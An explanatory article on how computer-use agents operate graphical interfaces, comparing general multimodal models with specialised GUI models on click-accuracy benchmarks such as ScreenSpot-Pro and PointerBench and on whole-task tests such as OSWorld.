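# Reliability of general multimodal models and specialised GUI models as computer-use agents

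## How a model operates a screen, and what makes it general or specialised

A computer-use agent consists of an AI model and the software that runs it, and it operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A user gives it a task in ordinary language, such as "save this file as PDF". The agent carries out the task through the graphical user interface (GUI), which is the windows, buttons, menus and text fields that a person would use. In principle it can use any program a person can, including the many that were not built to be controlled by other software.

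Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 computer-use agents and 33 datasets in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*. They describe an early period dominated by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and is rewarded for those that work. Researchers then switched to building agents on large language models and on models that also read images, and progress sped up.

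General models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, operate computers as one of many tasks. Specialised models, such as ByteDance's UI-TARS and H Company's Holo3, are trained for screen work. The specialised models clicked far more accurately than general ones in 2024 and 2025, but by late 2026 the leading general models were ahead on most measures. A comparison between the two kinds therefore means little unless it gives a date and names the models.

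### One turn of the loop

Suppose a document is open in LibreOffice Writer, a free word processor, and the user asks for a PDF. The model itself never touches the computer. It takes in text and pictures and produces text, and a separate program, the harness, turns that text into mouse and keyboard events. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, and Google's equivalent documentation describe nearly the same cycle:

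1. The harness sends the model the request and a screenshot.
2. The model picks a subgoal. Writer keeps its PDF command in the File menu, so the subgoal is to open that menu.
3. The model chooses a type of action. OpenAI's tool has nine: click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, press a key, drag, move the pointer and take a screenshot.
4. The model fills in the details, which for a click means a position. Google's models state positions on a grid from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen. The word "File" might be at (25, 50).
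5. The harness converts the position and clicks. On a screen of 1440 by 900 pixels, (25, 50) becomes 36 pixels from the left edge (25/1000 × 1440) and 45 from the top (50/1000 × 900).
6. The harness takes a new screenshot, which now shows the open menu, and sends it back.

The next turn begins there. The model takes several more turns to find the export command, accept its options, type a file name and press Save. The loop ends when the model's reply contains no further action.

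Models vary in how they return actions. OpenAI's early model for developers, computer-use-preview, returned one action per turn. The current tool accepts a batch of actions, which the harness runs in order before it takes the next screenshot. This saves time, but the model can't see the screen between actions, so if a menu opens slowly, the remaining actions can fail. Google's newer models attach a short statement of intent to each action, and a safety system may require the user to confirm the action first.

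Some harnesses also let the model write scripts or give it a text description of the screen's contents. A system with these extras can finish a task without clicking anything, so its score is a poor measure of how well it operates a screen.

### Where a turn goes wrong

A model can make mistakes because the harness shrinks screenshots to save money, which blurs small text and icons. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it also revised the score of an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on a test of whole desktop tasks. The score rose from 64.7% to 74.0% with a setting that kept screenshots at their original resolution.

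The model next has to locate the target by turning a description such as "the File menu" into a position on the screen, which researchers call grounding. Misplaced clicks can come from poor grounding, but they can also come from an error in the harness. If the harness halves the width and height of a screenshot but doesn't double the coordinates the model returns, every click lands halfway between the target and the top-left corner. OpenAI's guide includes a reminder to do this conversion. It is worth checking the coordinate frame, the scale in which the model states positions, before attributing misplaced clicks to the model.

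Choosing the right action requires knowledge of the program. Writer's "Save As" window doesn't offer PDF, which is under the export commands, so a model that needs a PDF has chosen the wrong action even if it clicks "Save As" accurately. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on real desktop software, found that the models of the time struggled mainly with grounding and this kind of operational knowledge.

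On longer jobs, the model has to keep track of what it has already done, but it can take in only a limited amount of text and imagery at once. OpenAI listed this limit as 8,192 tokens (the small chunks into which models divide their input) on the model page for *computer-use-preview*, which leaves little room for a history of screenshots. GPT-5.4 accepts up to a million tokens.

To check its work, the agent reads the new screenshot instead of assuming that the last click worked. For example, if a PDF of the same name already exists, a confirmation window may open before the file is replaced. The agent would be wrong to report success at that point, because the new PDF has not been saved.

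An agent may stop with the task half done, or keep clicking until it uses up its step budget, the maximum number of actions it may take. It may also stop to ask permission, which is sensible when a user is present but a failure in an unattended test. OpenAI trained its first computer-use model to seek confirmation before sensitive actions, so in the sample benchmark task published with *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), OpenAI told the model in the prompt that nobody would be watching and that it should not ask.

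### Two measures

Click accuracy is the share of test items on which the model's predicted point falls inside the box marked around the target. The model gets a still screenshot and a description of the target, and answers with a position. No program responds to the click, so the test measures only how well the model sees and locates the target.

Task success rate is the share of whole tasks that end in the required state or answer. In OSWorld, software sets up the starting state of a real computer, the agent attempts the task, and a script written for that task checks the result. For the PDF example, the script could look for a file with the right name and contents. The route doesn't affect the score, so an agent that misses the Save button twice and hits it on the third try still gets full marks.

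A high score on either click accuracy or task completion does not guarantee a high score on the other. If any miss made the task fail, and misses were independent, a model with 95% click accuracy would complete a 20-click task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Real agents can do better because they can notice a miss in the next screenshot and try again, or use a keyboard shortcut instead of clicking. They can also do much worse because they can choose the wrong button and click it accurately.

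OpenAI's 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* gives click-test and whole-task scores for two of its general models. On the click test ScreenSpot-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% and its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7%, with about two-thirds fewer misses. On OSWorld 2.0, a later version of the desktop test, they scored 65.7% and 72.6%, so the shortfall fell by only a fifth. The comparison is loose because the two tests use different screens and the OSWorld 2.0 score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. Still, if missed clicks were the main thing holding these models back, we would expect a far larger gain on whole tasks.

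Sager and colleagues argue that task success, measured in a standard way, should become the norm for comparing agents. That seems right for someone deciding whether to use an agent. Click accuracy is more useful for working out why an agent failed.

### Three kinds of system

Xie and colleagues sort the entries on their results board into three categories. A general model has broad abilities, such as conversation and coding, and can be prompted to use a computer. A specialised model is trained specifically as a computer-use agent. Its other abilities are out of scope, and its developers' reports don't emphasise them. An agentic framework, or combined system, organises one or more models into a fixed workflow. Commonly, a GPT model plans and a specialised model finds where to click.

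Developers usually make a specialised model by taking a base model that can already read text and images and training it further in stages.

The first stage of training usually teaches the model to locate elements on a screen. Developers collect screenshots in which the position of each element is known, and pair each element with a description. Web pages are a convenient source because the browser already has the position of every button and link. The model then learns to give an element's position from its description through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce correct answers. In the next stage, the model learns what to do at each step from recordings of people or other agents doing whole tasks. Sager and colleagues call this behaviour cloning and found its use increasing.

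Reinforcement learning often follows. In its simplest form, the model outputs a point and gets a reward of 1 if the point is inside the target's box and 0 otherwise. This suits the task better than training the model to copy, which teaches it one particular point, typically the centre of the button, and counts a harmless click a few pixels to the side as an error. The reward is the same for every point on the button, which matches how click accuracy is measured.

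But rewarding a model for single clicks doesn't teach it to remember, check or stop. To teach those skills, developers have to let the model attempt entire tasks and reward the outcome, which requires computers for the model to use and a reliable way to tell whether each task succeeded. Two models called "specialised" can therefore be quite different if one specialises in clicking and the other in finishing tasks.

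### The labels blur

Developers now train general models for computer use, although the definition of a general model suggests that general ability and prompting are enough. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-5.4 "includes new training for this kind of work". The distinction between general and specialised models therefore depends partly on what a developer chooses to emphasise, and the same model could change category if it were described differently.

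The leaderboard is inconsistent in how it classifies models as general or specialised. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results dated 7 August 2026, lists EvoCUA, from the Chinese company Meituan, as a general model, although the "CUA" in such names stands for computer-use agent. It lists OpenAI's computer-use-preview as specialised. It also lists one version of ByteDance's UI-TARS as general and another as specialised, although both cite the same paper. The average score for each category therefore partly reflects these labelling decisions.

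OpenAI and Google have moved computer use from separate models into their main ones. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, released in January 2025, combined reinforcement learning with the vision of GPT-4o, then a leading general model. OpenAI labelled computer-use-preview a "specialized model". In March 2026 it presented GPT-5.4 as its first general-purpose model with native computer use, and a month later it announced that it would retire computer-use-preview. OpenAI's *Deprecations* list shows a shutdown date of 23 July 2026 and names GPT-5.6 Terra, a general GPT model, as the replacement.

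Google also started with a specialised model, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and described in Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025). Quiros's *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (June 2026) announced that computer use was now part of the main Flash model. Google now marks the separate model as legacy and recommends Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The new models replaced the old ones as products, but the training methods may not have been merged, since neither company explained how much of the old model's training went into the new one. In 2024, comparing a general model with a specialised one roughly tested whether screen training helps. Both kinds of 2026 model have had screen training, so a comparison now reflects differences in their size and in how much else they learned.

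Sager and colleagues also report a shift "from specialized agents toward foundation-model-based agents", but they use "specialized" in a different sense. UI-TARS and Holo3 are built on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses, so the shift is not evidence of a move away from specialised GUI models like these.

### What "reliable" can mean

Calling an agent reliable can mean that it clicks where it should, that it finishes new jobs in programs it does not know, or that it does the same job properly every time. People often mean the last of these, which a single test run cannot measure.

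Small trials that OpenAI published with its Computer-Using Agent in January 2025 show that an agent able to do a task may still fail at it often. The agent entered a shopping list into the to-do app Todoist correctly in 10 attempts out of 10. In an online HTML editor it succeeded in 4 out of 10, and OpenAI said it struggled with interfaces it had seen little of in training and was imprecise at editing text. On a site for hiring venues, it found a suitable concert hall in 8 attempts out of 10 when the prompt spelled out the hours and suggested checking the filters, and in 3 out of 10 when it didn't. Ten attempts are few, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in fourteen, but with the less detailed prompt the agent still usually failed at a task it could do.

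An average score over many tasks doesn't show how consistently an agent completes each one. Suppose two agents both score 80%. One always completes the same four-fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. If both agents attempted every task twice, the first would succeed both times on 80% of the tasks and the second on 64%. A user could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but would have to check every result from the second.

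## Click tests on still screenshots

Click accuracy is the easier of the two measures to collect, because the test uses only still screenshots. Each item pairs one screenshot with one instruction, such as "delete file or folder", and the model has to put a single point inside the target's box. If a model returns a box instead of a point, testers use the centre of that box. Any click outside the target's box counts as a miss, even if it is only one pixel off.

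No program has to run during the test, so researchers can include commercial software that they could not easily give to an agent. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses screenshots of programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD. It does not test whole tasks because the programs' licences could have caused legal trouble.

### The ScreenSpot tests

Most published click scores come from one family of tests. *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, ScreenSpot. Four graduate students took more than 600 screenshots of phones, desktop computers and websites, drew boxes around elements that people often use, and wrote an instruction for each. The test has 1,272 instructions, and their targets are either text or icons and similar controls.

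*OS-ATLAS* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found wrong boxes or instructions in about 11.32% of ScreenSpot's items, or about 144 of them. It corrected these and released the result as ScreenSpot-v2, with the same number of items. With that many errors in the original test, a difference of two or three points between good models means very little.

ScreenSpot-Pro is much harder. Li and colleagues recruited people with at least five years' experience with a program and had them run a capture tool during their normal work. The experts pressed a shortcut key to freeze the screen, then marked the target and wrote the instruction on the spot. The test's 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, cover 23 applications for programming, design, engineering, science and office work, along with Windows, macOS and Linux themselves.

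ScreenSpot-Pro is difficult mainly because its targets are small relative to the screen. The experts mostly used screens larger than 1920 by 1080 pixels, and some screenshots span two monitors. The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot.

Li and colleagues also turned off monitor scaling, the setting that enlarges text and buttons on high-resolution displays. People with such displays often leave it on, so an agent on an ordinary office computer would probably have larger targets to click than the test's screenshots show.

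### The early gap

*Think Twice, Click Once* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares general and specialised models on the original ScreenSpot. GPT-4o scored 18.1%, while three specialised models scored between 75.1% and 77.4%. Those three had about 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training, and a rough measure of its size), which was very small even then.

General models already differed a lot from one another. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 53.2%, almost the same as SeeClick, the specialised model that Cheng and colleagues trained and released with the test. Gemini scored 76.2% on text in phone apps but only 32.0% on icons in web pages.

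GPT-4o's score is approximate because it depends on how the tester asks for a position. On the desktop text items, Tang and colleagues list it at 21.1%, while *WinClick* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists it at 35.5%. Both figures are far below the scores of the three small specialised models, which ranged from 76.3% to 85.6% on those items.

Li and colleagues found that models did poorly on ScreenSpot-Pro. GPT-4o hit 0.8% of the targets, and the best specialised model they tested, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 18.9%. SeeClick fell from 53.4% on ScreenSpot to 1.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Training on screenshots had helped it with large targets in small images, but almost none of that benefit carried over to the harder test.

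### Why the models missed

Wu and colleagues point out that most models of the time had seen few screenshots in training. The general model Qwen-VL could already locate objects in photographs, but it scored 5.2% on ScreenSpot. Cheng and colleagues built SeeClick by training Qwen-VL further on about a million examples, most of which paired an element of a web page or phone app with its position, and the score rose to 53.4%.

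SeeClick also stated positions coarsely, giving each coordinate as a fraction of the screen to two decimal places, such as (0.49, 0.40), so it could name only about 10,000 points. The average target contains about 200 of these points in ScreenSpot but only about seven in ScreenSpot-Pro. A small ScreenSpot-Pro icon can fall between the points, which makes a correct answer impossible. Later models use three decimal places, which gives a hundred times as many points.

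Shrinking the screenshot hurt accuracy more. SeeClick took 448 by 448 pixel images as input. At that size, the average ScreenSpot target is roughly 63 by 63 pixels, which is large enough, but the average ScreenSpot-Pro target is only about 12 by 12.

Larger images don't automatically improve accuracy, though. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained the model in *POINTS-GUI-G* on images of at most 2000 by 2000 pixels, and it did badly on larger test images. They then raised the limit in training and also shrank the test images to fit the old limit, which together added more than 10 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. So some errors that look like poor vision come from a mismatch between the image sizes used in training and testing.

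OS-Atlas-7B hit 28.1% of the text targets and 4.0% of the icons. Li and colleagues counted a target as an icon only if it had no text label. Professional programs have too many functions to label every button, and their makers assume that users know the symbols. Those symbols seldom appear on web pages, which supplied most of the training data.

### Near misses

A model can miss a click because it failed to identify the element the instruction referred to, or because it identified the element but clicked slightly off target. Cheng and colleagues measured how far each of SeeClick's predictions on ScreenSpot was from the centre of the target. Most of the wrong predictions were close to the target, so the researchers concluded that the model usually recognised the element but lacked precision.

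A click that lands near the target doesn't establish that the model identified the right button and only misjudged its position, though that is plausible. Programs group related buttons together, so a model that picks "paste" instead of "copy" will also land close to the target. A better check is to enlarge the area around the first guess and ask the model again. If it had identified the right button, the second click should be more accurate.

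Li and colleagues ran this check on ScreenSpot-Pro, although their aim was to raise the score. They cropped a 1024 by 1024 pixel square around OS-Atlas-7B's first guess and gave the model only that square. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 40.2%. The second click can succeed only if the target is at least partly inside the square, so on at least 21% of all items the first guess missed the target but landed near it. Smaller squares gave lower accuracy (25.1% at 512 by 512) because they cut away the surroundings that help to identify a button.

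Cropping also removes other buttons that the model might wrongly choose, which may account for some of the gain. It can't correct a first guess in the wrong part of the screen. In one example, the model was told to delete a file or folder, but its first guess led it to a file tab in a code editor in the background, so the enlarged crop showed the wrong window.

To deal with such cases, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest where the target was likely to be, such as the toolbar of the open file window or the area near a related button. OS-Atlas-7B then searched there, which raised the score to 48.1%. GPT-4o could hit almost no targets itself, but it could evidently predict roughly where programs put their controls.

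GPT-4o's own scores are consistent with this. It scored about nine times as high as random clicking on ScreenSpot and about eleven times as high on ScreenSpot-Pro. A model that could narrow each target down to a tenth of the screen, then guessed within that area, would get roughly these results. The ScreenSpot-Pro figure is based on only about 13 hits, so this is a very rough estimate.

### How the order reversed

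Specialised models improved quickly on ScreenSpot-Pro during 2025. *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for about twenty models, some from the developers' papers and some from the paper's own tests. The best specialised model listed is GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct, from February 2026, at 71.1%. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released the following month, scored 44.5% in the paper's own tests.

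The later general models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored well above both. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra separately in September 2026 for *Grounding PI* and got 93.2%, against OpenAI's own figure of 92.7%. The two results differ by about seven items out of 1,581, which is well within the range of chance.

In the table, the dates for the models that Zhang and colleagues list are release dates.

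| Model | Kind | Date | ScreenSpot-Pro | Zooming or other tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 2025 | 0.8% | No | Li and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B | Specialised | 2025 | 18.9% | No | Li and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B, second look | Specialised | 2025 | 40.2% | Cropping | Li and colleagues |
| OS-Atlas-7B guided by GPT-4o | Combined system | 2025 | 48.1% | Cropping and search | Li and colleagues |
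| UI-Venus-Ground-72B | Specialised | August 2025 | 61.9% | Unclear | Zhang and colleagues |
| MAI-UI-8B | Specialised | December 2025 | 65.8% | Unclear | Zhang and colleagues |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct | Specialised | February 2026 | 71.1% | Unclear | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | General | March 2026 | 44.5% | Unclear | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 2026 | 76.9% | Unclear | OpenAI |
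| GPT-6 Astra | General | September 2026 | 93.2% | Unclear | Yu and colleagues |

The tools column matters because cropping alone more than doubled OS-Atlas-7B's score. Scores with and without zooming are therefore not directly comparable. Yu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, which may also have helped. Such differences in setup would need to have a very large effect to explain a lead of more than 20 points over the best specialised model in the table, but they make smaller differences between rows hard to interpret.

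The date of the crossover is uncertain because GPT-5.4's 44.5% comes from a single outside test, and a harness that shrinks screenshots can lower a model's score by many points. With another set-up, GPT-5.4 might have scored closer to the specialised models or matched them.

GPT-6 Astra leads, but general models as a group have not overtaken specialised ones. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Max, a large general model from Alibaba, scored 55.1%, though about a tenth of its answers were in a form the testers' software could not read. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 25.4%, but Yu and colleagues caution that their prompt and answer format may not have suited it. Their own GroundingPI, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to locate things in many kinds of images, scored 65.8%.

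Good models now get similar scores on the older tests. On ScreenSpot-v2, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.9% and GroundingPI 96.2%, a difference of about 22 items, but on ScreenSpot-Pro they are 27 points apart. Astra still misses icons more often than text on ScreenSpot-Pro, though the gap is now modest. In engineering software, it hit 95.4% of text targets and 85.9% of icons.

### Skill or familiarity

A high score on ScreenSpot-Pro may reflect a general ability to locate things on a screen, a lot of practice with the 23 programs in the test, or both. An instruction such as "click the dodge tool" in Photoshop is hard to follow without knowing what that icon looks like. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gives developers a reason to collect training data from the tested programs instead of building a skill that works everywhere.

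As evidence, they compare scores on ScreenSpot-Pro with scores on UI-Vision, a less famous click test that covers different desktop programs at lower resolution. Fourteen of the specialised models on their list scored over 20 points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro than on UI-Vision. GPT-5.4's gap was 6.6 points. The table shows some of these models, along with the results Zhao and colleagues report for their own specialised model, POINTS-GUI-G.

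| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | UI-Vision | Gap in points | UI-Vision score as a share of ScreenSpot-Pro score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B (October 2024) | 18.9% | 9.0% | 9.9 | 48% |
| OpenCUA-32B (August 2025) | 55.3% | 26.3% | 29.0 | 48% |
| MAI-UI-8B (December 2025) | 65.8% | 40.7% | 25.1 | 62% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct (February 2026) | 71.1% | 37.4% | 33.7 | 53% |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B (February 2026) | 59.9% | 49.9% | 10.0 | 83% |
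| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 44.5% | 37.9% | 6.6 | 85% |

Zhang and colleagues caution that the gap does not directly prove overfitting, where a model fits one test so closely that its score stops reflecting its ability elsewhere. The two tests differ in software and design, and the models differ in training data.

Zhang and colleagues note that early models such as OS-Atlas had smaller gaps than recent ones, but a model that scores 18.9% can't have a gap of 20 points. As a share of its score (last column), OS-Atlas lost about as much on UI-Vision as GUI-Owl-1.5 did, and it came out before ScreenSpot-Pro existed, so nobody can have tuned it to that test. Much of the growth in the gap seems to come from higher scores. GPT-5.4 has an unusually small gap, but so does POINTS-GUI-G, a specialised model, so small gaps are not specific to general models.

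An experiment by the same team is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues trained their own model, Phi-Ground-Any-4B, mostly on artificial screens. They then trained it further on click tasks only, using screenshots of common software found through a search engine. Its score rose from 26.3% to 41.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro and from 15.8% to 29.7% on UI-Vision, but fell from 44.4% to 36.5% on CUActSpot, a new test that needs little knowledge of particular programs. Exposure to common software raised the scores on both click tests without making the model better at operating a screen in general.

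CUActSpot is the team's own test, with 206 hand-made items. Besides clicking buttons, the model has to place a cursor between two words, drag the corner of a table cell, move shapes on a slide, and trace the outline of an object in a photograph. Three people who had not written the items tried each one, and the team removed any that people could not do. GPT-5.4 scored 63.6%. OpenCUA-32B came next with 52.5%, and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct, which had beaten GPT-5.4 by 27 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, scored 15.4%.

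The order changes dramatically, though differences in skill may not explain all of it. A model trained only on single clicks may never have learned to give the two points that a drag requires. With 206 items, the scores are also fairly noisy. But the gap between 63.6% and 15.4% is much too large to be noise, and an agent that can't select a line of text will struggle in a word processor.

An earlier test gave a similar result. In 2025 Hui and colleagues made WinSpot, a click test with over 1,000 screenshots from 14 Windows programs. Two specialised models, SeeClick and CogAgent, had hit 72.2% and 74.2% of the desktop text targets on ScreenSpot. On WinSpot they scored 15.7% and 13.3%, slightly below the general model GPT-4V at 18.3%, so they lost their whole advantage on software they had not been trained on. Hui and colleagues' own model, which they had trained on Windows screenshots, scored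 56.2%.

So the early lead of specialised models came partly from familiarity with the software, and some of the high scores of 2025 and 2026 probably did too. That familiarity is useful to someone who wants an agent for Photoshop, but the score is a poor guide for a company whose program no model developer has seen. It is unclear how much familiarity explains GPT-6 Astra's 93.2%, but Astra also led on OSWorld-G, another click test, with 86.7% against 74.8% for GroundingPI.

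### What a still picture leaves out

In a click test, the instruction names the thing to click, so the model doesn't have to decide whether clicking is the right action. Wu and colleagues tested models on tasks where they did have to decide. They used recordings of people carrying out tasks on Android phones, and scored the type of action (click, type, scroll) separately from the position.

In one version of this test, the model was given both the overall goal and an instruction for the current step, and OS-Atlas-7B got 50.9% of the steps entirely right. When it was given only the goal, its score fell to 29.8%. GPT-4o scored lower overall in both versions. With only the goal, GPT-4o chose the right type of action more often than OS-Atlas-7B (63.1% against 57.4%), but it scored lower because its click positions were correct less often (30.9% against 54.9%). A click test would have shown the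 difference in click positions but not GPT-4o's advantage in choosing the type of action.

Recorded tasks are more forgiving than real ones because, after a mistake, the next question shows the screen from the recording, as if the mistake had never happened. They are also harsher because the scoring accepts only the recorded action, though there may be several sensible ways to continue. Cheng and colleagues found steps where SeeClick was marked wrong for an answer that could also have been correct.

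In 2024, click accuracy was still a reasonable stand-in for the ability to do tasks. Cheng and colleagues compared versions of SeeClick from successive stages of its training and found that those with higher ScreenSpot scores also did better on three sets of web and phone tasks. When a model misses half of its targets, almost any improvement in clicking will help it complete tasks.

By 2026 the connection between click-test scores and task completion was much weaker. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 plan every step of each OSWorld task, with a limit of 30 actions, and had different models choose where to click. The system completed 44.1% of the tasks when GPT-5.4 also chose the clicks. It completed 37.7% with GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Instruct, which had scored 71.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and 42.4% with Phi-Ground-Any-4B, which had scored only 26.3%. Differences of a few points on 369 tasks could be partly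 due to chance, but there is no sign that GUI-Owl's 45-point lead on the click test helped the system complete more tasks.

This is partly because an agent in a live program can recover from a missed click. It can also click every target correctly and still stop before saving the file, which a test with one screenshot per question can't detect.

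## Which targets each kind of model misses

A click accuracy score averages over very different targets. A spreadsheet cell is fairly large and has an address, such as B14, while the space between two letters is a few pixels wide and looks like every other space on the line. Several tests from 2026 score such targets separately. The best specialised models come close to the best general models on ordinary buttons and menus, but fall far behind on text and on targets that require some reasoning to identify.

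### PointerBench

The most detailed of these tests appeared in October 2026. Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *PointerBench*, tested both kinds of model on 1,500 items, each with a screenshot of 1024 by 768 pixels and an instruction. The items form three suites of 500:

- **Spreadsheets:** cells, headers, corners, thin borders, the handles for resizing rows and columns, and cells that the instruction identifies by colour or by their position relative to another cell.
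- **Text:** words, single characters, punctuation marks, cursor positions and longer passages, in six languages.
- **Professional applications:** icons, text labels and other controls, with five items for each of 100 programs.

For most items the model must give a point, but for 134 items in the text suite it must give a box, for example around a paragraph or an invoice field. The box must cover at least 90% of the target, and the target must fill at least 70% of the box, so a box can be somewhat too large but can't miss much of the target.

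All the screens are artificial, including the imitations of professional programs, so the researchers knew the exact position of every border and letter. Scores in the real programs could differ. The screen size may also suit Claude models. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) shrank the screenshots in *ComponentBench* to exactly 1024 by 768 for a Claude model because Anthropic recommends that size.

Sacco and colleagues gave every general model the same prompt, which asked for positions in pixels. They ran 39 specialised configurations (each a model plus any extra processing around it), using the prompt each one's developers intended and software that reads its usual coordinates.

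| System | Kind | Spreadsheets | Text | Professional applications | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | General | 97.6% | 69.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General | 98.8% | 63.2% | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 97.8% | 53.4% | 82.0% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 63.2% | 25.0% | 50.4% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP | Listed as specialised | 68.4% | 34.0% | 75.4% | 59.3% |
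| GTA1-32B | Specialised | 65.0% | 29.6% | 70.2% | 54.9% |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | Specialised | 64.2% | 25.8% | 73.6% | 54.5% |

The best entry on the specialised list, at 59.3%, is a general model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, using multi-view prediction (MVP). MVP runs the model on several altered views of the screenshot and combines the answers. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 50.7% without MVP. The best model trained for screen work, GTA1-32B, scored 54.9%.

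General models recently overtook specialised ones on this test too. Twelve of the 39 configurations beat GPT-5.4, but none came within 18 points of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Buttons, letters and borders

The two kinds of model are closest on professional applications, where Claude Fable 5 scored 82.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP scored 75.4%, a difference of 35 items out of 500. Even the leading general models miss icons more often than text labels. Fable hit 92.9% of the text labels but only 71.1% of the icons, and GPT-5.6 Sol hit 75.3% of the icons. Across the four leading general models, icons made up 38% of the items and 57% of the failures. The early specialised model OS-Atlas-7B had the same weakness on ScreenSpot-Pro, but it was far more severe.

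On text the gap is 69.6% to 34.0%. The table breaks this down by target.

| Target in the text suite | Items | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP | GTA1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 112 | 90.2% | 76.8% | 69.6% | 70.5% |
| Single character | 27 | 70.4% | 48.1% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Punctuation mark | 23 | 78.3% | 56.5% | 43.5% | 39.1% |
| Cursor position | 187 | 64.7% | 51.9% | 34.2% | 22.5% |
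| Text in a control | 17 | 82.4% | 100.0% | 76.5% | 88.2% |
| Box around text | 134 | 56.0% | 30.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The zeros in the last row exaggerate the gap. Many specialised models can output only a point, so they fail all 134 box items however well they perceive the screen. UI-Venus-Ground-7B, a specialised model that does return boxes, got 11.2% of them right. An agent needs points to click and drag, so these items are a poor measure of how well it would operate a computer. On the other 366 items, the calculated scores are 74.6% for Fable and 46.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP. Excluding the box items shrinks the gap from 36 points to 28, so they account for only a small part of it.

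Single characters are difficult partly because they are small. The median text target covers about 225 pixels, the area of a 15-by-15-pixel square, compared with about 1,000 pixels for targets in the professional applications. But Sacco and colleagues found that, across all targets, models were only 10.7 points more accurate on the largest quarter by area than on the smallest.

Leading general models can point precisely enough to hit a letter. In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) asked vision-language models (VLMs, which read both images and text) for the centre of a single black dot. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were accurate to about one pixel. A page of text is harder because the model has to pick the right place from hundreds of similar ones.

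Cursor positions fit this explanation. Models did fairly well at locating the start of a line or the start or end of a paragraph, which stand out on the page. When they had to locate a position just before, just after or between particular words, no general model got more than half right, and the specialised models all scored below 24%.

A live agent can try again after a miss. *See, Point, Refine*, a Microsoft project on programming tools, let GPT-5.4, Claude and Qwen models look at the result of each attempt and correct it. The models clicked more precisely this way than with a single try.

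In spreadsheets, specialised models find cells well but often miss the lines between them. UI-Venus-2-9B hit 89% to 100% of cells and headers, depending on the type, but only 32% to 56% of borders and resize handles, which can be as thin as one pixel. The leading general models do much better on these thin targets but still miss some. Fable hit every ordinary cell and header but only 25 of the 32 row-resize handles.

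The largest gap is on cells that the instruction identifies by their distance from another cell. UI-Venus-2-9B found 1 of 33, while the four leading general models got 95% to 98% of relative references right. To follow such an instruction, a model has to find the other cell, count rows or columns from it, and then click, so a model that can locate any named cell will still fail if it can't count.

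General models can do this counting in their reasoning, and much of their lead depends on it. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna's average score fell from 72.7% to 51.6%, slightly below GTA1-32B, which outputs a click directly. Its spreadsheet score fell from 92.0% to 58.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score, also without reasoning, fell from 77.7% to 67.5%. Sol then scored 76.8% on professional applications, about level with Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP. Its lead on text shrank from 19 points to 6, but it still led by 17 points on spreadsheets.

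### The right place on the wrong scale

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% on PointerBench, where always clicking the centre of the screen would score 0.3%. Gemini found most of the targets, but it gave their positions on a grid from 0 to 1000 when the prompt asked for pixels.

Suppose the target is a button that spans x = 256 to 320 and y = 384 to 400 in pixels. The model finds it and answers (281, 510) on its grid. If the scoring software reads these numbers as pixels, the x value happens to be in range, but the y value is 110 pixels below the bottom of the button, so the item counts as a miss. Converting the answer to pixels gives:

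- x = 281 × 1024/1000 ≈ 288
- y = 510 × 768/1000 ≈ 392

The point (288, 392) is the centre of the button.

On a screen of this size, the two scales differ by at most 24 pixels horizontally, but the vertical difference grows steadily from top to bottom and exceeds 230 pixels at the lower edge. An answer read on the wrong scale can therefore still hit a target near the top of the screen, which is probably how Gemini scored 3.1%.

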